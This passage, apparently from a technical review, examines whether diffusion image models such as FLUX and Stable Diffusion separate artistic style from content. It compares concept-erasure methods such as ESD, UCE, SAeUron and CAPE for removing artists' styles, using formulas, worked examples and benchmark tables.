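By comparing prompts, Mazur and colleagues found a feature for watercolour in layer 11 of the part of FLUX that processes the picture. Its graph contained no features related to the object in the picture, which they interpret as confirmation that it doesn't depend on content. They traced it to five simpler components, two in the part of FLUX that processes text and three in the part that processes the picture. They name four of them:

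| Component | Location | What activates it |
|---|---|---|
| Pastel | text, layer 6 | phrases such as "pastel-colored" and "lavender-colored" |
| Light haze | text, layer 7 | words such as "light haze" and "smoke" |
| Steam | picture, layers 8 to 10 | clouds and steam |
| Multicolour | picture, layers 8 to 10 | bright, many-coloured things such as flags and coloured pencils |

The team then adjusted all five together for the prompt "a cat, watercolor painting". Strengthening them produced looser washes and spills of colour, and weakening them produced a more realistic portrait. The subject was still a cat in both cases.

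Mazur and colleagues present the watercolour case as an illustration, not a measured effect. In ten other experiments, annotators judged pictures without knowing how the team had produced them. The team did not evaluate the watercolour case this way because style has no yes-or-no test of success. They found the case during an exploratory search in which they inspected about 2,000 features and built about 150 graphs.

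The graph contains no object features, but this is limited evidence because information about the cat could be in the errors or in the weak connections that the team removed. In the team's simplified graphs for picture features, earlier features account for only 46 per cent of the target's value on average, errors for 30 per cent, and the original inputs for 12 per cent.

The team also tested when the style takes effect. Suppressing the text features for watercolour in the first two of four denoising steps removed the style, while suppressing them in the last two did not visibly change the picture. This was a single example, but in the same test on cats, which used 36 pictures, early suppression removed the cat 72 per cent of the time and late suppression never did. This supports the earlier evidence that FLUX determines both style and subject early.

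### Separate from content, or built from shared parts?

The watercolour graph fits two accounts that can both be true. FLUX may represent watercolour separately from the subject, and it may assemble watercolour from parts that it also uses for other styles. Pastel colours and haze don't depend on whether the picture shows a cat or a house, but they also appear in misty photographs and many oil paintings. If FLUX uses the same components for those pictures, weakening them would affect those pictures too. Mazur and colleagues didn't test this, but adjusting the same five components for prompts in other styles would be an easy way to do so.

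Some of the components may not be separate from content, since clouds, steam, flags and coloured pencils are all things a picture can show. FLUX may be reusing what it has learned about the soft edges of steam to paint soft edges in watercolour. In that case, the graph contains no features for the cat, but it does contain features that help to depict other subjects.

The team's experiments on colour, which did use blind judgments, show a clearer link with content. A feature in layer 10 responds to red areas on any object, but its sources include features for things that are usually red, such as tomatoes. When the prompt asks for a white stop sign, the features for "stop sign" increase the red feature's activation, and FLUX often paints the sign red. Across eight prompts like this, the model used the requested colour 36 per cent of the time. Suppressing the red feature and three of its sources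 raised this to 82 per cent, but it also destroyed the object in 14 per cent of pictures, including every picture for "a blue strawberry on a white plate". Colour is part of style, but for some objects FLUX can't change it without losing the content.

Xu and colleagues' results give some support to the idea that each style has separate features, since a feature chosen for one style had almost no effect on another. But they chose only features that were much more active in one style than in the rest, which excludes any that several styles share. Shared features could account for some of the style that remained after suppression.

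### Are there features for named artists?

Watercolour is a medium that thousands of artists have used in different ways, so these results may not apply to a single artist's style. Xu and colleagues included Van Gogh among their ten styles, but their averages combine his style with others, such as mosaic and pencil drawing.

In *Through Van Gogh's Eyes*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) passed 500 paintings by Van Gogh and 500 by Monet through Stable Diffusion 1.4 and recorded the activity at the narrowest part of the U-Net. On a two-dimensional plot of this activity, the two artists' paintings formed separate groups, even after the team had added noise to the paintings. The model's internal activity therefore differs between the artists, but as with CSD's matches, the difference could come partly from their subjects, since Monet painted many water lilies and Van Gogh many portraits.

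They then trained a small network for each artist, using between 500 and 1,800 of the artist's works. At every denoising step, it calculates an offset $\Delta h_t$ from the current activity $h_t$ and adds it:

$$h_t\leftarrow h_t+w\,\Delta h_t,\qquad \Delta h_t=f_t(h_t).$$

The number $w$ controls the strength of the style. Every painting had the same caption, "A painting", so the network had to learn from the pictures and not from the artist's name. The network produced recognisable styles for Van Gogh, Monet and Renoir. The Van Gogh offset also gave more varied pictures than his name did in ordinary Stable Diffusion. His real paintings scored 0.34 for variety, pictures made with the offset scored 0.30, and pictures made with his name scored 0.18. The name seems to evoke a few famous paintings more than his work as a whole.

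This shows that an artist's style can be added at one place in the network, but not that the model already had a direction for it. Lee and colleagues trained the offset instead of finding it in the model, and it depends on the network's current activity, so it can differ from one picture to another. The offset also affects content. Without a separate method to preserve the subject of the original photograph, the content visibly deteriorated. Even with that method, their Van Gogh pictures scored 0.29 for change in content, compared with 0.12 to 0.19 for three other ways of training the model on his work.

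### Learning style and content as separate vectors

Another approach is to train a network to separate style from content, whether or not the generator does so. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive-Augmented Flow Matching for Style-Content Disentanglement*, did this with CLIP's picture vectors. Their method, CAtFM, builds on an earlier one called SCFlow. Both learn from sets of three pictures. One has the right content in any style, another has the right style with any content, and the last combines the two. If $z_c$, $z_s$ and $z_{cs}$ are their CLIP vectors, the network learns to move between

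$$x_0=[z_c,z_s]\quad\text{and}\quad x_1=[z_{cs},z_{cs}].$$

Running it forwards combines a content and a style, and running it backwards splits one picture into two vectors.

SCFlow trains the network only to perform this mapping accurately, and its style vectors still contain information about objects. When the team turned the style vector of an ink painting back into a picture, recognisable parts of the original subject appeared. CAtFM adds a contrastive loss that pulls together the content vectors of pictures with the same content and the style vectors of pictures with the same style. With this loss, much less of the subject appeared in the team's examples. The team also tested whether each vector could be matched to the correct written description.

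| Vectors | Content correct (%) | Style correct, familiar styles (%) | Style correct, new styles (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, not separated | 75 | 68 | 66 |
| SCFlow | 49 | 60 | 39 |
| CAtFM | 77 | 89 | 72 |

SCFlow did worse than the CLIP vectors it started from, which suggests that learning to combine style and content doesn't by itself teach a network to separate them. CAtFM did better because it used labels for both style and content, but its advantage over CLIP was much smaller for styles that weren't in its training data.

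Li and colleagues don't assume that either the content vector or the style vector is pure. Splitting a picture gives one vector for its content in an average style, and another for its style with the average content for that style. Their synthetic training pictures combine each style with many subjects, so the average content should contain little that is recognisable. It would be recognisable for a painter who kept to one subject, such as Antoine Blanchard.

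## How is a style removed from a model?

The most direct way to remove a style is to retrain the model without the artist's pictures, which may be why Stable Diffusion 2.1 imitates Greg Rutkowski so badly. But retraining takes a lot of computation: *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) gives a figure of 150,000 GPU-hours for training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on data without explicit images. It is also hard to find every picture from which a model learned a style, including copies and imitations. Most researchers therefore alter an already trained model, which they call concept erasure. Each method works cleanly only if the model represents style in a certain way, so the results are also evidence about whether style is separable.

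### Training the model to avoid a name

The method that Gandikota and colleagues introduced, ESD, needs only the artist's name and no pictures. It uses two copies of the generator, one frozen and one in training. At each training step, the copy in training partly denoises a picture from a prompt such as "Van Gogh". The frozen copy then predicts the noise in that picture twice, once with the name and once without it. The difference between the two predictions is the push that the name gives the picture. The copy in training learns to produce the opposite push:

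$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)\leftarrow\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t)-\eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,c,t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t)\right].$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the frozen copy, $\theta$ is the copy in training, $c$ is the name, and $\eta$ sets the strength. Suppose that at one position the frozen copy predicts 2 without the name and 5 with it. The name raises the prediction by 3, so with $\eta=1$ the copy in training learns to predict $2-3=-1$ when the prompt contains the name. Training takes 1,000 steps.

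Classifier-free guidance then magnifies this reversal. With a guidance scale of 7.5, the original model's prediction is $2+7.5\times3=24.5$. If training leaves the prediction without a prompt unchanged, the edited model's prediction is $2-7.5\times3=-20.5$. The name still affects the picture, but now moves it away from what the name used to produce.

ESD can train a model against content as well as style. Stable Diffusion sometimes generated cottages when the prompt asked for a woman in Thomas Kinkade's style, so his name probably steers the model toward cottages too, and ESD would train against them. *Unlearn in Context* (Pham, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with removing people. When a model unlearns Barack Obama, its half-finished pictures may also contain a business suit or an American flag, and the training target doesn't specify which of these to remove.

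One method uses pairs of prompts that share a context. For example, it trains the model to treat "Henry Cavill waving" like the same prompt with a neutral replacement for the actor's name. For a style, the pair could be "a cottage by Kinkade" and "a painting of a cottage". Both prompts include the cottage, so the training doesn't push the model to unlearn it. A theorem by von Kügelgen and colleagues uses pairs in a similar way.

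The result of ESD also depends on which weights it changes. Gandikota and colleagues tried training only the cross-attention weights or only the other weights. When they erased Van Gogh by changing the other weights, many other artists' styles also lost some of their features. Changing only cross-attention mostly affected prompts that named him, so they recommend this version for styles. This suggests that the other weights hold ways of painting that many artists share, while cross-attention connects them to a particular name. If so, the recommended version may mainly disconnect the artist's name from the style.

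Thirteen participants took part in a test of whether people still recognised the erased styles. They saw five real works by an artist and one more picture, then rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the same artist had made the additional picture. The test covered the styles of four living or recent artists, including Kinkade and Kelly McKernan, and the style of the series *Ajin: Demi-Human*.

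| Picture | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Real work by the same artist | 3.85 |
| Stable Diffusion, unedited | 3.21 |
| Real work by a similar artist | 3.16 |
| Stable Diffusion with a negative prompt | 2.22 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 2.00 |
| ESD, cross-attention only | 1.12 |

ESD's rating is close to the minimum, so the artists' names stopped producing their styles. But the prompts were generic, such as "Art by [artist]", and named no subject. An unrelated picture would also have received a 1, so the ratings don't show whether ESD removes a style while leaving the subject unchanged.

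Another kind of fine-tuning treats a style as a direction in the model's weights. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) compares ESD with several other methods, including one based on "task vectors". That method first trains the model to produce more of the unwanted concept, then goes back to the original weights and moves them in the opposite direction. It can remove Van Gogh's style without damaging other images only if the weight changes that improve the model's imitations of Van Gogh have little effect on the rest of its output.

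### Steering away while the model runs

The two other methods in the table leave the weights unchanged. A negative prompt puts the artist's name, $n$, where guidance normally uses an empty prompt:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z,n)+s\,(\epsilon_\theta(z,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z,n)).$$

If the prompt is "a cottage" and the negative prompt is "Kinkade", the formula strengthens whatever distinguishes an ordinary cottage from a Kinkade. In the user study, however, the main prompt also named the artist. When $c$ and $n$ are almost the same, the difference in the brackets is close to zero, which leaves $\epsilon_\theta(z,n)$, the prediction for a picture in the style the user wants to avoid. This may be why participants still saw some resemblance.

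Safe Latent Diffusion, designed for unsafe content, also uses guidance to move the picture away from a listed concept. Gandikota and colleagues used an artist's name as that concept. Like ESD, both methods rely on the idea that comparing predictions with and without a name isolates the style. ESD makes the comparison during training, while these methods make it at every step of generation.

Anyone who has the weights can undo the removal by running the model without the negative prompt. A company that keeps the model on its own servers avoids this problem, and it can turn the suppression off for prompts that don't need it.

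### Rewriting what a name means

Erasure can also target the point where the prompt enters the picture. In cross-attention, a matrix $W$ turns each text vector $c$ into a key or a value, $Wc$. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, proposed UCE, which replaces these matrices with new ones. The user supplies a list $E$ of names to erase and a list $P$ of names to preserve, and UCE chooses the $W$ that minimises

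$$\sum_{c_i\in E}\lVert Wc_i-v_i^*\rVert^2+\sum_{c_j\in P}\lVert Wc_j-W^{\text{old}}c_j\rVert^2.$$

The first sum moves each erased name to a new output $v_i^*$. For an artist, this is the old output for the word "art", so "Kelly McKernan" comes to mean little more than "art". The second sum holds the preserved names where they were. The best $W$ has an exact formula,

$$W=\Big(\sum_E v_i^*c_i^T+\sum_P W^{\text{old}}c_jc_j^T\Big)\Big(\sum_E c_ic_i^T+\sum_P c_jc_j^T\Big)^{-1},$$

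so the edit needs no training and takes less than a minute.

A small example shows what happens to names on neither list. Suppose text vectors have two numbers and $W^{\text{old}}$ is the identity, which leaves every vector as it is. The style to erase is $(1,0)$, and to keep the arithmetic simple we send it to zero instead of to "art". One retained style, $(0.6,0.8)$, must stay exactly the same. Sending $(1,0)$ to zero makes the first column of $W$ zero. Keeping $(0.6,0.8)$ fixed then requires 0.8 times the second column to equal $(0.6,0.8)$, so

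$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.75\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The new matrix turns an unlisted style, $(0.8,0.6)$, into $0.6\times(0.75,1)=(0.45,0.6)$. The listed style is unchanged, but the unlisted one has become 0.75 times the listed style, so a request for the unlisted painter would now produce a weaker version of the listed painter's style.

Real text vectors have hundreds of dimensions, so the vectors for different styles can overlap much less. UCE can also add a mild constraint in every dimension to keep $W$ close to its old value. But a linear edit that changes one name still changes any unlisted name whose vector overlaps with it. Gandikota and colleagues found that they had to list about 500 artists to protect the unlisted ones, even when erasing only ten.

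Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection*, remove a direction from the text vectors without a list of names to preserve. Their method, SAFER, assumes that each prompt's vector is roughly a multiple of one direction for the style, plus something for the object and some noise. It finds the style's direction, then changes the cross-attention weights so that they ignore it. Applied to the same example, this projection simply sets the first number to zero:

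| Style | Before | After UCE | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Retained and listed | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) |
| Unlisted, similar to the erased style | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.45, 0.6) | (0, 0.6) |
| Unlisted, unrelated to the erased style | (0, 1) | (0.75, 1) | (0, 1) |

Projection damages every style that overlaps with the erased one, including the style that UCE protects. Projection doesn't change the unrelated style, but UCE does, to make up for what the protected style would otherwise lose. Neither method can preserve all the other styles unless the erased style's vector has no overlap with theirs.

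To test their assumption, Chen and colleagues collected prompts about many objects in Monet's style and found that a single direction accounted for most of the variation in the text vectors. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the prompts share words such as "painting" and "style" as well as Monet's name, and the main direction could reflect any of these. Prompts about aeroplanes gave a similar result.

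They also wanted to catch prompts that evoke a style without using the artist's exact name, such as "Vincent Gogh" or "Starry Night". So they learned a new "word" from a reference picture, a technique called textual inversion, and used it to find the direction. The direction then no longer depends on the artist's name, but a word learned from one painting could describe the painting's subject as well as its style.

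Other researchers check after each edit for inputs that can still produce the erased concept. In *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024) start with UCE, then calculate which text vector would now come closest to producing the old output for the erased name, and erase that vector too. They repeat this three times for nudity but do it only once for artistic styles, and the whole process takes about three seconds.

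Another approach is to edit the text encoder, which processes the prompt before it reaches cross-attention. *Editing Massive Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) does this for up to 1,000 artists, again replacing each name with "art". Erasing styles required changing fewer encoder layers than the method's default setting, and the paper describes it as a less challenging task. This may be because a style request usually depends on a single name, while people can ask for a dog in many different words. If so, styles are easy to erase because of how people ask for them, which doesn't tell us how the generator renders them.

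### Switching off a style's features

Methods based on sparse autoencoders try to act on the style itself. Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, trained one on the activity of a single block in a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. To find the features for a style, they calculate each feature's share of the total activity in pictures with that style and subtract its share in other pictures:

$$\text{score}_i=\frac{\mu_i(\text{style})}{\sum_j\mu_j(\text{style})}-\frac{\mu_i(\text{other})}{\sum_j\mu_j(\text{other})}.$$

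Here $\mu_i$ is the average activity of feature $i$. A feature that responds strongly to everything scores close to zero because its share is similar in both sets. Only features with extremely high scores are treated as part of the style.

While the model generates a picture, SAeUron checks whether any of these features is more active than usual. If so, it multiplies the feature's activity by a negative number, scaled by how active the feature normally is in that style. A feature with an activity of 2 and a normal level of 1.5 ends up at $-1.5\times2=-3$. The decoder then subtracts the style's direction from the picture, which goes further than switching the feature off. SAeUron leaves unchanged any part of the model's activity that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

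Cywiński and Deja tested this on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark that combines 50 styles with 20 objects. After they removed a style, a classifier no longer recognised it in 96.8 per cent of the pictures generated from prompts for that style. The classifier still recognised the other styles 98.7 per cent of the time and the objects 98.1 per cent of the time. Removing objects succeeded less often, 84.2 per cent of the time, and the classifier then recognised the styles in only 76.8 per cent of pictures.

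This is some of the best evidence that a style can be removed separately, but the test conditions made that easier. The model had been fine-tuned for the benchmark on these same styles and objects. The benchmark also pairs every style with every object, so no style is tied to particular subjects, as Rembrandt's and Kinkade's are. The styles include "Bricks" and "Cartoon", which are much easier to tell apart than Monet and Sisley.

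Cywiński and Deja also report that the style features were active in the background but not on the object, which they take as a sign of precision. This is puzzling because if the features for "Bricks" are inactive on a cat, suppressing them can't directly change how the model paints the cat.

SAeUron depends on its autoencoder having learned suitable features. It removed some concepts that were missing from the autoencoder's training data, but less accurately. *SAEmnesia* (2025) points out that training an autoencoder without labels can spread one concept over several features, and uses labels to avoid this. SAeUron slows generation by about 10 per cent. As with a negative prompt, anyone who has the weights can run the model without it.

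### Deciding when to intervene

Tian, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing*, put the autoencoder in the text encoder instead. It has 524,288 features, of which at most 64 are active for each token. For each artist to be erased, they list the features that the artist's name activates most, then drop any that a set of retained artists and ordinary captions also activate. They switch off only the features left on the list, so if both Monet and a retained Impressionist activate a feature for hazy light, that feature stays on.

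An autoencoder never reconstructs its input perfectly, so running every prompt through it would slightly change every picture. To avoid this, the method first compares the original text vector with its reconstruction and uses the size of the difference to detect whether the prompt contains an erased concept. If it does, the generator receives the altered vector, and otherwise it receives the original.

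Tian and colleagues erased 100 artists from Stable Diffusion 1.4 at once. The average CLIP score for those artists fell from 29.72 to 19.88, while the score for 100 retained artists stayed at 29.02. The second result is less impressive because the team had used the retained artists to train the autoencoder and to choose which features to leave on. Prompts written by real users are a fairer test, since the team used them for neither purpose. The score for those prompts fell slightly, from 32.17 to 31.91.

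The erased "styles" include the Brothers Grimm, who collected fairy tales, and Chris Claremont, who writes comics. Neither name refers to a way of painting, so the generator probably learned to associate each with a mixture of subjects and other people's illustrations. The method can erase these names as easily as Camille Pissarro's because it searches the text encoder for features of the name. This doesn't require the image network to represent style separately from content, so the method's success isn't evidence that the network does.

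### Why region masks fail on styles

To protect the rest of a picture, some methods erase a concept only where it appears. One of them, Receler, adds small "erasers" to the network and trains them with a penalty for changing anything outside a mask. In Tian and colleagues' notation, the penalty is

$$\frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L}\lVert o^l\odot(1-M)\rVert^2,$$

where $o^l$ is the eraser's output in layer $l$, and $M$ is 1 where the concept appears and 0 elsewhere. An object detector supplies the mask.

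This penalty makes sense for a dog, but Monet's style gives the detector no object to outline. If the detector finds nothing, the mask $M$ is zero everywhere, and the penalty discourages the eraser from changing any part of the picture. If the mask covers the whole picture, the penalty disappears.

Tian and colleagues report that Receler failed to erase artistic styles and suggest the mask as a possible reason. When they used it to erase 100 artists, the CLIP score fell almost as much for the retained artists (4.1 points) as for the erased ones (4.8 points), so Receler did have an effect, but not a selective one. It did remove celebrities, whose faces have a definite place in the picture, but it also damaged the faces of celebrities it was meant to keep.

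Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, found that another region-based method, GLoCE, removed too little of an artist's style. Their own method, NLCE, also uses regions, but it removed the styles of Van Gogh and Kelly McKernan. This is consistent with the other results, because NLCE's first stage changes the text's keys and values for the whole picture, and that stage alone may have removed most of the style. Only the second and third stages look for regions where traces of the concept remain.

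Shi and colleagues tested the contribution of each stage for flowers, dogs, celebrities and explicit content, but left out artistic styles because style "lacks localized or neighbor-structured semantics". The lack of localization fits the evidence from Receler and supports the earlier objection to giving a style its own region in an attention map. But it is doubtful that styles lack neighbours, since CSD confuses Monet with Sisley, and an erasure is most likely to damage such closely related styles.

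### Erasure in FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3

The developers of ESD, UCE and SAeUron all worked with U-Nets, and some of their methods transfer to newer models more easily than others. ESD needs little change. Its training target just uses the velocity $v$, which FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 predict, in place of the noise:

$$v_\theta(z_t,c)\leftarrow v_{\theta^*}(z_t)-\eta\left[v_{\theta^*}(z_t,c)-v_{\theta^*}(z_t)\right].$$

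This is equivalent to the original formula, since the velocity determines the noise. It's less clear which weights to train. FLUX has no separate cross-attention layers, so the version of ESD that works best for styles has no direct equivalent.

UCE is harder to transfer because its formula needs a fixed text vector for each name, while FLUX changes its text vectors from block to block. A single calculation therefore can't set the result for every block. An engineer could apply the edit where the text first enters the network, or change the text encoder. But FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 use more than one encoder, so a name erased from CLIP could still reach the image model through T5.

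Researchers have begun to design methods for these networks. *EraseAnything* is a method for rectified flow transformers, the type of network used in Stable Diffusion 3. *Mosaic* (2026), which cites it, blends vector fields to erase several concepts at once. Zarei and colleagues use their localization method to choose which blocks to fine-tune. They report that training only those blocks is faster, needs less memory and better preserves the output for unrelated prompts than training every block.

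How much this helps probably depends on the artist. Van Gogh's style involves about three times as many of PixArt-α's blocks as most styles do, so training the model to forget it would change much more of the model.

Feature-based removal also carries over to transformers, though less successfully so far. Xu and colleagues adapted SAeUron's rule, but about half of the style remained. This may be partly because they used models that had not been fine-tuned on a grid of styles and objects. They also changed only one feature at a time, so a style spread over several features would have partly survived.

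## What else changes when a style is removed?

To test whether a style can be removed without changing anything else, researchers would ideally check every other painter's style and every subject that the generator can produce. In practice, they check a sample and count any unwanted change as collateral damage. The amount of damage they find depends heavily on which styles and subjects they sample.

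### Three scores for each erasure

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) introduced the benchmark on which SAeUron later did well in *UNLEARNCANVAS*. They started with 400 photographs, 20 for each of 20 kinds of object, and used a commercial photo editor to restyle each one in 60 styles. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the resulting images and trained a classifier to identify the style and the object in a picture.

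These ready-made styles are easier to score than real painters' styles. When the team trained a classifier on WikiArt, it identified the style correctly for 85.4 per cent of real paintings but only 56.7 per cent of generated ones, so a wrong answer after an erasure would have been little evidence that the style was gone. On the benchmark's own styles, accuracy on generated pictures was about 98 per cent.

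The team tested nine erasure methods. After each erasure, they measured how often the classifier no longer detected the erased style in images prompted with it, still recognised the other styles, and still recognised the objects. A perfect method would score 100% on all three measures.

| Method | Erased style gone (%) | Other styles recognised (%) | Objects recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 98.6 | 81.0 | 94.0 |
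| UCE | 98.4 | 60.2 | 47.7 |
| Scissorhands | 95.8 | 80.4 | 43.3 |
| EraseDiff | 92.4 | 73.9 | 98.9 |
| SalUn | 86.3 | 90.4 | 95.1 |
| SPM | 60.9 | 92.4 | 84.3 |
| Concept Ablation | 60.8 | 96.0 | 92.7 |

No method did best on everything, and the methods that did the least damage left much of the style behind. ESD and UCE removed styles equally well, but UCE did far more damage. Zhang, Fan and colleagues conclude that content is harder to preserve than other styles. This was true of six of the nine methods, but with ESD, SalUn and EraseDiff, other styles were harder to preserve.

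A low score for objects could mean that the model represents style and content together, or just that the edit was clumsy. High scores are more informative. ESD removed nearly every trace of a style that the classifier could detect while leaving 94 per cent of objects recognisable, so removing the style did not require the much larger losses seen under UCE. However, the benchmark's even grid of styles and objects makes it easier than usual to remove a style while preserving objects.

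ESD shows a similar pattern with real painters. In a test in *GRACE* (2026), ESD erased Van Gogh from Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the CLIP score for Van Gogh fell by 6.5 points. Scores for Picasso, Monet and Rembrandt fell by between 2.0 and 3.0 points, with Monet's falling almost half as much as Van Gogh's. The score for general images fell by only 0.3 points, so they still matched their prompts about as well as before.

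Removing objects damaged styles more than removing styles damaged objects. After ESD erased an object from the UnlearnCanvas model, the classifier recognised styles only 44 per cent of the time. Many of the pictures had no clear object and looked like waves or foliage, so the classifier may have had little to judge the style by.

The team also tried to erase a single combination, such as dogs in Van Gogh's style, while keeping cats in his style and dogs in Picasso's. ESD stopped 91 per cent of the unwanted pictures, but afterwards the classifier accepted only 5 per cent of pictures of other objects in the same style and 15 per cent of pictures of the same object in other styles. Unrelated prompts still worked 84 per cent of the time. SalUn preserved much more but removed the combination only 42 per cent of the time.

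Zhang, Fan and colleagues suggest that ESD did badly because it trains on a single prompt, which doesn't specify what to leave intact. A more fundamental reason may be that the model builds a Van Gogh dog from one representation of dogs and another of Van Gogh, which would leave nothing specific to the combination for ESD to remove. If that explanation is right, the failure is modest evidence that style and content are separate.

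Erasing several styles one after another can also cause sudden damage. In a test with six styles, UCE's average score for everything it was meant to keep fell from 81 per cent after the first erasure to 29 per cent after the second. A developer who handled artists' requests one at a time might therefore see no sign of a problem after the first request.

### Is a style spread over more layers than an object?

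*From Concept Erasure to Style Purification* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) argues that artists' styles are the wrong kind of target for erasure. According to the paper, an object is a fairly compact unit inside the model, while a style is spread out, so removing a style disturbs more of the model.

To test this, they used an erasure method called SPEED on Stable Diffusion 1.4, erasing 73 artists' styles, 100 objects and 100 celebrities one at a time. They counted an erasure as successful if fewer than 3 per cent of pictures still showed the concept. Then they went back to the original model and replaced just one of its 16 cross-attention layers with the edited version. If $E_u$ is how far the score for the erased concept falls when only layer $u$ changes, that layer's share of the effect is

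$$p_u=\frac{\max(E_u,0)}{\sum_{j=1}^{16}\max(E_j,0)},$$

and the dispersion of the effect is

$$N=\frac{1}{16\sum_{u=1}^{16}p_u^2}.$$

If only one layer contributes, the sum of squares is 1 and $N$ is 1/16. If all 16 contribute equally, $N$ is 1. Multiplying $N$ by 16 therefore gives an effective number of layers.

| Erased concept | Dispersion $N$ | Effective number of layers | Share of strongest layer (%) | Share of strongest five (%) |
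|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artist styles | 0.702 | 11.2 | 20.9 | 65.8 |
| Objects | 0.635 | 10.2 | 26.2 | 70.0 |
| Celebrities | 0.229 | 3.7 | 72.4 | 89.3 |

Styles are the most dispersed, as Zhang, Zhang and Liu predicted, but only by about one layer out of 16. Objects are also spread out, which agrees with Zarei and colleagues' finding that knowledge of animals is spread out in FLUX. Celebrities are much less dispersed than everything else.

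Even that contrast is uncertain, because the team scored celebrities with a face-recognition program and the other two groups with CLIP. A small change to a face can make a recogniser fail, so the formula would attribute most of the effect to the first layer that caused that change. CLIP scores change more gradually and also fluctuate at random. The formula counts random falls but sets random rises to zero, so noise alone could make an effect appear to come from many layers. Scoring all three groups with CLIP would show how much of the difference is real.

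The experiment also examines only one erasure method, SPEED, and another might remove the same style by changing fewer layers. The figures measure SPEED's changes to the model, so they are only indirect evidence of how the model represented the style beforehand.

### Does the damage stay close to the erased style?

In a second experiment, Zhang, Zhang and Liu looked at what else changed when they erased 50 artists' styles and 50 objects. For each style or object, they chose 24 other concepts: eight near, eight at a middle distance and eight far. For "airplane", the near concepts included a drone and a hot air balloon, the middle ones a harbour and an airport terminal, and the far ones a laundry basket and a pillow.

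They generated pictures of all 24 before and after the erasure and measured the damage to each as

$$D=\frac{D_{\text{content}}+D_{\text{style}}}{2}.$$

The content term combines CLIP with DINOv2, a newer version of DINO. The style term is the change in CSD. If an erasure damaged all the concepts equally, each group of eight would account for a third of the total, or 0.333.

For styles, the near group received 0.345 of the damage and the far group 0.325, which is close to an even spread. For objects, the near group received 0.394 and the far group 0.294. Using Gram matrices instead of CSD gave almost the same result. Of the eight concepts damaged most by each erasure, about 3.0 were near and 2.6 were far for styles, compared with 3.7 and 2.0 for objects.

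Where the damage falls matters for methods such as UCE, which protect a list of concepts to be retained. If the damage stays close to the target, a developer can list the target's closest neighbours. If it spreads across all styles, most of the affected ones will be missing from any short list, as the unlisted style was in the earlier worked example.

But the "far" concepts are less different from the target for styles than for objects. A pillow has almost nothing in common with an aeroplane, while the far concepts for an artist, such as a pop art screenprint, are still pictures in some artistic style. That alone could make the damage look more even for styles.

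The style prompts were also descriptions rather than artists' names, and some specified content. For example, one of the near concepts for the German landscape painter Caspar David Friedrich was "misty mountain painting". We therefore can't infer from these prompts how erasing one named painter affects another. The shares don't measure how much damage an erasure did, since one that barely changed anything could also produce an even split.

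### Suppressing a style only when someone asks for it

Zhang, Zhang and Liu conclude that developers should leave the model's weights unchanged and suppress a style only when a user prompts for that style. Their method, CAPE, compares an anchor prompt with a positive prompt that shares its style and a negative prompt that shares its content. For Van Gogh, the anchor might be a café in his style, the positive a harbour in his style, and the negative the same café in the style of Maurice de Vlaminck.

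CAPE records the U-Net's activity for all three and looks for directions $u$ that give a high value of

$$\frac{u^T\Sigma_{AP}\Sigma_{PA}\,u}{u^T(\Sigma_{AA}+\lambda\,\Sigma_{AN}\Sigma_{NA})\,u}.$$

Here $\Sigma_{AP}$ measures how the activity for the anchor and the positive varies together, and $\Sigma_{AN}$ does the same for the anchor and the negative. The top of the fraction rewards directions that follow the shared style, and the term with $\lambda$ penalises directions that follow the shared content. CAPE keeps the 15 best directions as the columns of a matrix $U$. During generation, it reduces them in the keys and values of self-attention:

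$$K_i'=K_i-\gamma_i\,K_iUU^T,\qquad V_i'=V_i-\gamma_i\,V_iUU^T.$$

The strength $\gamma_i$ varies across the picture from 0.6 to 1.8 and is highest where activity along the style directions is strongest. Values above 1 reverse this activity instead of just cancelling it. CAPE does not change the queries because doing so disturbed the layout more.

The team compared CAPE with seven other methods on seven artists, using three prompts and five random starts for each. In the table, a larger number means a larger change in style, except in the last column.

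| Method | Gram matrix change | CSD change | Fall in CLIP style score | Objects recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPEED | 0.057 | 0.137 | 2.55 | 95.9 |
| ESD, cross-attention only | 0.097 | 0.366 | 4.30 | 93.4 |
| MACE | 0.108 | 0.274 | 4.88 | 97.3 |
| CAPE | 0.149 | 0.248 | 3.01 | 97.5 |

CAPE scores best on Gram matrices, ESD on CSD and MACE on the CLIP score. This disagreement makes sense because the measures respond to different features. Gram matrices register colour and texture, which CAPE is designed to suppress. CSD can also pick up other features that an artist's pictures share, so a picture that keeps Van Gogh's composition may still score as his work. CAPE preserves objects better than MACE by only 0.2 points.

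None of these style scores shows whether a style was removed cleanly. Zhang, Zhang and Liu point out that the CSD distance can grow just because the whole picture has changed. The same is true of the Gram distance on which CAPE did best, since a picture full of strange textures would also be far from the original.

Their check on the 15 directions is more directly relevant to separability. They measured how strongly the directions responded to shared style and to shared content in new pictures, and also tried other ways of choosing the directions.

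| How the directions were chosen | Response to style | Response to content | Fall in CLIP style score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAPE | 10.157 | 10.170 | 2.7 |
| Positive and negative swapped | 10.152 | 10.174 | 2.6 |
| At random | 6.643 | 6.654 | 1.7 |

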